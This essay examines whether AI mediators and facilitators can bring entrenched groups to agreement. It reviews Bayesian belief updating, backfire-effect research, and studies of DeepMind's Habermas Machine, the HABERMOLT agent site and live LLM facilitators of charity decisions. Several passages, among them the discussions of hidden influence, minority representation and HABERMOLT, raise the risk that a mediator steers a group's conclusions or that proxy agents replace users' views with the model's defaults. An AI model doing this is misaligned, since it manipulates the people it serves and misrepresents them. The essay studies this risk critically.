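# Can AI-mediated deliberation restore agreement between people who have stopped updating?

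## What it means to stop updating, and what would count as agreement

Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons before forming or revising a judgment. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system helps people who disagree do this. An AI mediator takes in the views of people who disagree and proposes text or terms they might all accept. An AI facilitator joins a live discussion to summarise, prompt or keep order, and leaves the outcome to the group.

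Such systems interest researchers partly because ordinary argument and correction often seem to fail. People with entrenched beliefs change them little or not at all when they meet contrary evidence, and groups who hold such beliefs can stay divided for years. Nyhan (2021) gives an example from the Iraq war in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*. After the 2003 invasion, the US government concluded that Saddam Hussein had possessed no significant weapons of mass destruction, and the press reported this widely. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found such weapons. Whether a mediator could help in a case like this depends on why the belief is stuck and on what we count as agreement.

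### Updating, in odds

Updating means changing one's confidence in a claim in response to evidence or argument. The usual standard for doing it well is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A person who gives a claim a 95% chance of being true holds odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. On meeting new evidence,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

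If Ann gives a claim 95% and Ben gives it 20%, they can both update correctly on the same evidence and still move further apart. Say a source they both trust publishes a report denying the claim, and such a report is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so Ann's odds fall from 19 to 4.75, or about 83%, and Ben's fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, or about 6%. The gap between them has grown from 75 points to 77, and someone who measured only the gap would conclude that the report had achieved nothing. After three more independent reports of the same strength, Ann would be at about 7% and Ben at about 0.1%, and most of the disagreement would be gone.

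Ann might instead think there is a 90% chance that the source would deny the claim whatever the truth, and a 10% chance that it reports honestly, in which case it issues a denial 80% of the time when the claim is false and 20% of the time when it is true. The probability of a denial is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.94, so the denial leaves her 94.7% confident in the claim. The economists Noor and Yang (2026) generalize this reasoning in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to a weighted mixture of two theories, the source as it describes itself and an alternative account of where its messages come from. The agent's trust is the weight on the first theory.

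Ann has followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though she looks closed-minded. Her trust in the source also drops from 10% to about 2.5% after the denial, because she would expect a denial from a source that always denies. Four denials from the source leave her at 94.8%, slightly higher than one denial did, because an unbroken run makes it look even more like a source that always denies. If Ben still trusts it, the first report alone widens the gap between them to 89 points. A mediator who responded to Ann's resistance with more material from the same source would have misread the problem. None of this means that her distrust is justified, since the 90% figure may itself be an entrenched belief.

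### Other reasons for staying put

Extreme starting confidence has a similar effect, even without distrust. Someone at 99.9% needs five of the four-to-one reports to fall below 50%, and someone at exactly 100% will never move. Psychological evidence suggests that people with strong priors (a prior is the confidence a person holds before the new evidence) can also move in the wrong direction. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) reviews two experiments, one on eight political issues and one on the Kennedy assassination, in which participants read opposing arguments. Those with strong priors moved further apart, while those with weak priors did not. The odds arithmetic explains slow movement but not movement in the wrong direction, and Jern and colleagues concede that their own models cannot account for the difference between the two groups either.

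High confidence is most dangerous in people who cannot tell when they are wrong. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, studied samples of 381 and 417 people and found that those with more radical political attitudes were worse at telling whether their own judgments were correct. This correlation doesn't show which causes which. The simulations in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* suggest a plausible mechanism. Agents who favour information that fits their current view remain closed to contrary information if they cannot recognise their mistakes. They do reasonably well if they lose confidence when they have made a mistake, because lower confidence makes them open to contrary information again.

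Another possibility is that people who seem unwilling to update in a survey have never seen good counterevidence. According to Nyhan's review, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 US election also read the fact-check. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that even committed conspiracy believers shift their views when an AI system answers their own reasons with evidence.

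Loyalty to a group can also stop people from updating. In a 2018 poll that Nyhan cites, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans accepted the finding that Russia had spread fake news to help Donald Trump. But 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans also believed the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote tallies. People in each party were more willing to believe what suited their side. Some may have given the loyal answer while privately knowing better, and partisan gaps do shrink when researchers pay for correct answers. But the gaps shrink only modestly on the most salient disputes, so Nyhan thinks most of those beliefs are sincere. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models people as weighing the fear of ostracism, or of admitting error, against the benefit of a more accurate belief. On this view, a person may have reason to reject even perfectly persuasive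 evidence.

### What became of the backfire effect

The more alarming idea that corrections make people hold their beliefs more firmly was popular for some years. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions then described an official report that Iraq had held no stockpiles of banned weapons. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who saw this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among the other students, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

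Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the press could explain this "backfire effect", since a reader who distrusts a correction should ignore it. That is true if the source would say the same thing whatever the facts were, like Ann's. But a reader who suspected the press of denying true claims more often than false ones would have reason to believe a claim more after seeing it corrected. Nyhan and Reifler preferred the explanation that people argue against the correction in their heads and end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with.

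Later tests mostly failed to reproduce this result. Nyhan and Reifler's second test of the Iraq correction, with simpler wording and a new group of students, moved conservatives toward the truth. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for backfire on a much larger scale. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) described an early version with 8,100 people and 36 topics, in which backfire appeared only on the topic of Iraq's weapons. The finished study had more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues, and Wood and Porter found no correction that triggered backfire. *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Nyhan now calls backfire extremely rare.

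Researchers have also challenged a weaker form of pessimism, the view that corrections do nothing. A much-cited meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced that null result to pooling two different kinds of effect in a single estimate.

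Corrections wear off, though. In the experiments of *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, the benefit was gone after a week. Even then, corrections did not generally backfire. There was only tentative evidence of backfire among people sceptical of the correction, and it depended on the measure used. Outside the laboratory, belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011 but was back at its old level by 2012. Nyhan attributes such relapses to fading memory and a steady supply of contrary messages from politicians and media on one's own side.

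Even a lasting correction may leave a disagreement unchanged, because part of the disagreement was never about facts. Two people can agree on how many murders the death penalty deters and still disagree about whether the state may kill, because evidence doesn't bear on that question. Nyhan and Reifler review earlier studies in which telling people the true share of immigrants in the population had little effect on their attitudes to immigration, while facts about crime and foreign aid did change opinions on policy. Opinions seem to depend on facts more for some issues than for others.

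### Should reasonable people end up agreeing?

Robert Aumann gave a famous argument in 1976 that they should. He proved that if two people start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for some event, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Intuitively, Ben's 20% gives Ann evidence. If he started from the same prior as she did, he must have seen something that led him to 20%, and she should take account of it. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis later proved that, with finitely many possible states of the world, two such people who keep announcing their figures and revising them will reach agreement.

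People who reach agreement by exchanging only their verdicts need not reach the truth. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, two people each see a different one, and both are asked for the probability that the coins match. Each says 50% and knows the other says 50%, so they agree, even though they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. This is a point in favour of deliberation, where people can exchange reasons as well as verdicts.

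Real disputes break most of the theorem's assumptions. People start with different priors. They do not always update by Bayes' rule, and they suspect each other of not doing so. Out of loyalty, they may adjust the probabilities they report, so others don't know exactly what they believe. Where values are at stake, there may be no event to assign a probability to. Later theorists showed that nearly identical priors, or something close to common knowledge, still produce near agreement, but the differences between people who have argued for years are probably larger than that.

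Worse, people who reason well can move apart after seeing the same evidence. Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. White is clearly winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. People can move apart like this only when they hold different views about some background factor that affects what the evidence means. If they agree on what it means, both must move in the same direction, as Ann and Ben did with the trusted report. Two people who meet in the middle, one becoming less confident of a claim and the other more, must also differ in this way.

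Jern and colleagues apply this to a classic 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side came away more confident. Suppose each reader thinks that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most experts disagree with the reader. A supporter can then dismiss the study that found no deterrence as biased and give extra weight to the one that found deterrence. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and an opponent's falls from 20% to about 12%. They claim only that the data cannot rule out this reasoning, not that the original participants used it.

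Their own experiment gives the idea some support. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, grouped into two classes, and then two conflicting test results for a patient. Under Bayes' rule, participants in one condition should have become more confident in the initial diagnosis, and 43% did, against 22% in a control condition where the tests cancelled out. That was with a reminder that the tests could not both be right. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain, so many people were not following the rule.

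Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that rational people can move further apart on several issues at once. For example, one person might lean liberal on both economic and immigration policy, giving the liberal position a 62.5% chance of being right on each, while an opponent holds the mirror-image view. Both then learn that either the liberal position is right on both issues or the conservative position is, but not which. The first person already considered "liberal on both" three times as likely as "conservative on both", so ruling out the mixed cases raises her confidence in the liberal position to 75% on each issue. Her opponent's falls from 37.5% to 25%.

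Such models can justify polarization only up to a point. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that a standard Bayesian's present opinion must match her estimate of her future rational opinion. If she can tell that reading about the death penalty will make her more sure of her view, she should be more sure now. Real people often can predict such shifts, and Dorst thinks the resulting polarization may still be rational, but the argument requires giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

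### Three things "agreement" can mean

If divergence can be reasonable, a smaller gap between people's opinions is not necessarily good, so it helps to distinguish three outcomes. Convergence means that people's opinions get closer together, whichever way they move. Endorsement is approval of a shared statement, which can rise even if private opinions do not change. Accuracy is how close a belief is to what the best evidence supports, and it applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

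Researchers usually ask people to rate a claim before and after an intervention, often from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They may then report the average change (the mean shift), the spread of opinions (usually the standard deviation, or SD), the gap between two parties' averages, or the share of people who cross the midpoint. The SD is also a unit of effect size. If people's ratings have an SD of 25, a 10-point shift is 0.4 SD.

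These measures can conflict. The table gives three invented outcomes for six people, three in each of two parties, who rate a false claim. Because the claim is false, their average rating is also their average error.

| | Before | Compromise | Uneven learning | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A ratings | 90, 80, 70 | 75, 70, 65 | 85, 75, 65 | 95, 85, 75 |
| Party B ratings | 30, 20, 10 | 65, 60, 55 | 10, 5, 0 | 25, 15, 5 |
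| Average rating (error) | 50 | 65 | 40 | 50 |
| SD | 31 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Gap between parties | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| People who crossed the midpoint | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| People who approve a shared text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Compromise nearly closes the gap but leaves the group further from the truth. Under uneven learning, everyone becomes more accurate, but the gap widens because party B learns faster. In the last column, all six approve a text, perhaps one calling for an independent inquiry, while their private views drift further apart. The first and last cases could each appear in a headline as "more agreement", and the second as "more polarization".

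The midpoint measure ignores how far a person moves. It counts a move from 55 to 45 but not one from 95 to 60, which is more than three times as large. Partly for this reason, Nyhan and Reifler used a five-point scale of agreement instead of a yes-or-no question.

Measuring convergence also requires a comparison group, because people can converge without deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online deliberations, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. People who answered the survey twice without deliberating consistently converged, while those who deliberated converged on some questions and diverged on others. Goyal and colleagues also measured how much people's order from least to most favourable changed, as when some former sceptics ended up more favourable than some former supporters. Deliberation changed this order more than the repeated survey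 did on 97% of questions in one event and 93% in the other. If everyone moves toward the average but the order stays the same, the cause may be conformity. A change in order is a better sign that people reconsidered, and it can't be detected from the spread of opinions alone.

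## The Habermas Machine: a mediator that writes a statement a divided group can endorse

Endorsement is the easiest of these outcomes to train an AI system for, because people can say directly how much they approve of a text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained such a mediator, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants never spoke to each other. The system collected everyone's views in private, like a human mediator who visits each side in a separate room, and then proposed a text to the whole group.

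### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. The questions concerned British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants first rated how far they agreed with a position on each question. Then, for each question in turn:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
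2. A generative model writes 16 candidate group statements based on all the opinions. This is a language model with 70 billion parameters, which DeepMind fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality.
3. A smaller language model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates. It learned from earlier participants' rankings to estimate how much someone with a given opinion would agree with a given statement.
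4. The system combines the predicted rankings using an election rule called the Schulze method, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several such winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks one.
5. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
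6. The participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

At the end of the session, participants again rated their agreement with the original positions. They knew throughout that an algorithm was writing the statements.

Most of the voting is simulated, because participants see only the few candidates that survive step 4. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's approval of the statements.

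*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, follows one session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote. A new proposal can break a deadlock, but a mediator can also use one to steer a group, changing what it decides, intentionally or not.

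### Why the counting rule matters

Suppose five people rank three statements. Three of them rank the statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. The Schulze method first compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats all the others always wins. Here A wins because it beats both B and C by three votes to two. But two people rank A last. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would pick B, which nobody ranks last.

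Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Among nine people, statement A might beat B by 7 to 2, B might beat C by 6 to 3, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then looks at chains of victories and scores each chain by the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory has a strength of 7 and B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 5. A therefore wins.

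DeepMind chose this rule partly because near-duplicates don't split the vote, which is important when a language model writes the candidates. If the model in the five-person example wrote A in three slightly different wordings, and each of A's supporters preferred a different one, C would win a count of first choices with two votes, against one for each version of A. Under the Schulze method, some version of A would still win.

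Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Say the three supporters of A rate it 7 out of 7 and rate C at 1, while the other two do the reverse. The table shows which statement wins if all five people rate B at 4, and which wins if they all rate it at 6.

| Rule | B rated 4 by all | B rated 6 by all |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze | A | A |
| Highest average rating | A (4.6 against 4.0) | B (6.0 against 4.6) |
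| Highest minimum rating | B (4 against 1) | B (6 against 1) |

The averaging rule can select a compromise that everyone likes, but people can exploit it. In the last column, A's three supporters could pretend to hate B by rating it 1, which would cut B's average to 3.0 and make A win. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason for using rankings, along with the difficulty of comparing how strongly different people feel.

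DeepMind's earlier version of the system did use ratings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, scored each candidate with the formula

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where u is a person's predicted agreement and α sets how much the rule cares about inequality. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, or utilitarian rule. As α grows, W approaches the rating of the least satisfied person, which is the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which in the first column of the table gives A 3.2 and B 4.0, so B wins.

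Yet when Bakker and colleagues tried different rules on real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. The candidates were probably too similar for the rule to matter, since a rule can only choose among the statements the generative model writes. The later system also had no mechanism for producing varied candidates, beyond excluding exact duplicates.

### The comparison with human mediators

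The 2024 study involved 5,734 adults living in the UK. To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues put 439 of them into 75 groups and randomly picked one member of each group to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. Each group then saw one statement from the AI and one from its mediator, without a round of critiques. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

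That is a modest advantage over amateur mediators, and the study did not test professionals. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's opinion. The panel found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The researchers emphasised speed more, since the system writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

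Critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may simply like a text better after putting work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

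Bakker and colleagues had already tested whether their system used people's opinions or only wrote bland text that anyone would accept. They secretly left out some group members' opinions. Those members' agreement with the resulting statements was about half a point lower than the others' on a seven-point scale, but they rated the statements' quality about the same.

### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured how united a group was by taking the difference between the share that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. A five-person group split three to two scores 20 points, and a unanimous one scores 100. After mediation, the score rose by about 8 points on average across three experiments. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

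People can converge just by answering a survey twice, as Goyal and colleagues found, so the study needed a comparison group. The comparison was 372 people in 75 other groups, who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their division did not change. This is good evidence that the procedure did more than expose people to other views, but weaker evidence that the AI contributed, because the comparison groups also skipped the critiques. In an exploratory analysis, human mediators produced similar convergence in the rounds where their statement beat the AI's, which suggests that private mediation may work whether a human or an AI does it.

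The effect was also small. When one member of a three-to-two group joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points. One such switch in every fifth group, with nobody else moving, would produce an average rise of 8 points. Like the midpoint measure in the previous section, the score doesn't capture changes in confidence among people who stay on the same side.

Participants' reports show that people can endorse a group statement without changing their minds. In 60% of rounds, they said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. But in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. Many people apparently approved of the statement because it put what they already thought into better words, or because they found it acceptable.

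The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It met for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
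| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two than for the other three. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that could be chance. Views on Brexit, where the researchers expected people to be most entrenched, did not move. This is the study's most relevant result for people who have stopped updating, and it is discouraging. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Tessler told an audience that the system's effects in general were similar, with small shifts and little change on deeply entrenched issues.

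### Minority views and hidden influence

Groups tended to move toward their majority. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority grew 20% to 26% of the time. This could be because the majority had better arguments, people conformed, or the statements favoured the majority.

To test the last possibility, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "agree" statement and a plain "disagree" statement, and measured where every opinion and group statement fell along it. They treated each group statement as a weighted average of the majority's opinions and the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion.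 After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, presumably because members of the minority had more objections to the first draft and the system took them into account.

This method measures which side a text leans toward, but not whether it includes a particular person's reasons. It is also fairly rough, since a text's position on the line accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

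The researchers used the same line to check whether the AI's leanings had caused the shifts in the citizens' assembly. For each group and question, they calculated the share of the system's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If biased statements had caused the shifts, groups that saw a larger share of these statements should have moved further toward agreement. The estimated effect was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, which is not statistically significant. In a similar test, they found no sign that seeing more statements on the majority's side moved groups toward the majority.

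These checks are useful, but they don't rule out influence. The 95% confidence interval on the first runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a considerable one. That test also depends on differences between groups, so if the system described prison reform equally attractively to everyone, all the groups might move together and the test would find nothing. A statement can also sit exactly at the median on the line while making a much better case for one side.

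### What the critics say

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and did not measure whether those statements were accurate. The system does not check facts, so if a group's opinions are ill-informed, its statement may be too. Five people who all believed that US troops had found banned weapons in Iraq could endorse a text that said so. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of people's opinions. They suggest adding expert testimony, as citizens' assemblies do, or an AI assistant that helps people learn about the topic before they write. They also warn that such an assistant could lead people to a predetermined conclusion.

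Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the procedure hardly counts as deliberation because people never meet. On this view, much of the value of deliberation comes from friction between people, which shows them what others care about. The Habermas Machine study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other, so we can't tell from its results whether they reached real understanding or the statements were just cleverly worded.

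In reply, the 2026 paper points out that people may write more honestly in private, where nobody can judge them. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. The paper concedes that it is still unclear whether a group needs trust to carry out what it has agreed. The answer probably depends on the task, since neighbours who must go on living together need trust more than strangers drafting a recommendation.

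Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the design's idea of democracy. The design treats agreement as the goal, confines people to private writing and rating, and leaves the rest to the machine. Even the agenda came partly from a language model, which generated the questions from examples the researchers had written. The researchers then removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández also thinks Google benefits from publicity about a socially useful AI, because a public that sees less risk in AI will demand less regulation.

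The 2026 paper's definition of "common ground" partly answers the objection to agreement as a goal, since the term can include a statement of what the group still disagrees about, or acceptance of an outcome because the process was fair. A mediator that told a group exactly where its members differ would be useful even if nobody changed their mind. But the system learned from approval ratings, and a precise account of a disagreement may not be what people rate most highly. The paper lists the question of who should control the system as unresolved.

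*AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) raises a different worry, that participants may have trusted the statements because they thought the AI was objective. People who do not realise that the designers chose the ranking method and the training data may trust the output more than they should. The comparison with human mediators cannot settle this, because it did not test how people would rate the same statements if they were attributed to a different author.

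The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik responded to the study in *Public opinion alone won’t save democracy* (2024). Their main point, which Ball quotes in *Can science save democracy?*, is that preventing democratic decline requires as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites as to individual citizens. This is a strong objection to the larger hopes for AI mediation, because a politician who gains from a dispute has little reason to end it when groups of five people find common ground. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It presents the statements as proposals for people to accept or reject, and says that nobody yet knows whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real, or whether trust in the system would survive a political fight.

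### From five people to a thousand

Much of the interest in AI mediation comes from its potential use with groups far too large for a human mediator. Language models can take in thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that a thousand people can endorse may have little content. It would also be hard to check, since no participant could read all the opinions it was based on.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could compare their table's statement with what they had written, then follow it through the later stages.

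But stages can distort the result. In the worst case, each stage would simply follow its majority. A view held by six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would then win, although only 216 of the 1,000 people held it. A minority of 30% spread evenly across the tables would lose at every table and vanish from the final text. Giving minorities weight at each stage, as the Habermas Machine did in small groups, would help, but researchers have yet to show that this works over several stages.

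Evidence from ordinary language models suggests that summaries of a large group's opinions represent minorities less well than the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as summarisers of public opinion. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the US on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their view differed from most people's, and scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by about 0.07 in their overall scores.

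People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as an argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%, but the summaries under-represented both. For the group chosen by software, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was at most 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups alone doesn't explain the difference.

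The scores came from a model trained on human ratings, and they correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48). The exact size of the gaps is therefore uncertain, though their direction was consistent. The finding doesn't contradict the proportional weights in the 2024 study, because these models wrote summaries for 1,000 people instead of five, without a simulated election or a round of critiques. But it means an organiser can't get the Habermas Machine's treatment of minorities just by asking a chatbot to summarise everyone's views.

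### When AI represents the participants too

People using an AI mediator must still find time to write, read and respond. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that work with a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join new deliberations without asking them. In each one, it writes an opinion for the user and ranks candidate group statements written by the agents. The Schulze method again picks the winner. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

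The agents' opinions were too similar to each other. On a standard measure of text similarity, where higher means more alike, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default answer on a topic was replacing the user's view, although they had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the people who did those interviews may have differed from the rest.

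They also compared ten ways of producing a final statement from the same opinions, using other language models as judges. The site's own method represented the agents best, but its statements were vague. Asking a single model to be specific produced the most practical proposals, with named actors and deadlines, but one of the two judges rated them much less representative. Each detail gives someone something to reject, so a mediator that aims for endorsement has a reason to avoid detail.

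Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site sends them a weekly email about something their agent has done, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. When a user makes a revision, the site can't distinguish a misrepresentation by the agent from a change of mind by the user. It also doesn't apply the correction to similar deliberations the agent has already joined. A researcher who measured the distance between agents' opinions in such a system could record convergence among people who had not read each other's views.

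## Live AI facilitators in a charity experiment: no more agreement, but different decisions

The Habermas Machine worked on written opinions from people who never spoke to each other, whereas a live facilitator has to follow a conversation and decide when to step in. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this well enough to bring groups closer together. In two Google DeepMind studies, 879 participants chatted by text in groups of three about how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they seem to have changed where some of the money went.

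### The task and the facilitators

Each group did three rounds. In each round, participants privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and then privately split it again. The average of the three final splits was the group's decision. Groups with more similar final splits got more weight in the real donation, which gave participants a reason to agree.

In the first study, 204 people had a different model as facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three models had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and settle on an exact split. The second study had 675 participants, used only Gemini, and compared two styles of facilitation with rounds that had no facilitator. The "summarization" facilitator restated people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. The "principles" facilitator looked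 for six common problems, such as one person going quiet or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it found one. Both facilitators were instructed not to introduce ideas of their own.

### What the consensus score measures

Parisi and colleagues scored each group's agreement from 0 to 100, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. Three people dividing money among three charities produce nine figures, and

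α = 1 − (average squared difference between figures for the same charity) / (average squared difference between any two of the nine figures)

The score is 25 + 75α, with negative scores counted as zero. A group scores 100 if its members' splits are identical, and 25 if they agree only as much as they would if the nine figures were shuffled at random.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First member's split | 80/10/10 | 40/30/30 |
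| Second member's split | 70/20/10 | 30/40/30 |
| Third member's split | 60/20/20 | 30/30/40 |
| Largest gap on any charity | 20 points | 10 points |
| α | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Score | 95 | 0 |

The members of group 2 split the money more similarly, but each favours a different charity, so the group gets the lowest possible score. The measure mainly reflects whether people share the same priorities. This quirk probably doesn't explain the main result, because Parisi and colleagues also measured the spread of the splits directly and found it fell by similar amounts with and without a facilitator.

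### No clear gain in agreement

Discussion itself brought people much closer together. The facilitators added little or nothing, as the results of the second study show.

| | No facilitator | Summarization | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from participants per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
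| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data don't rule out a small benefit. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but the average gain was smaller with the principles facilitator than with none. There was also limited room for improvement, because the median score after an unfacilitated discussion was 100, so in about half of those rounds people ended up with identical or nearly identical splits on their own. We can't tell from the first study whether facilitation helped, because every round had a facilitator.

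Participants in the second study still preferred the facilitated rounds, by a statistically significant margin. Those who cared most about how the money was allocated were the least likely to prefer no facilitator. In the first study, people preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, even though consensus rose by 28 points with Haiku and only 17 with GPT-5 mini, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku also wrote the least, about 230 words per round. The other two each wrote more than 500, around five times as much as the three humans combined. Parisi and colleagues warn that the preference for facilitation may partly reflect novelty.

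### Feeling included and being included

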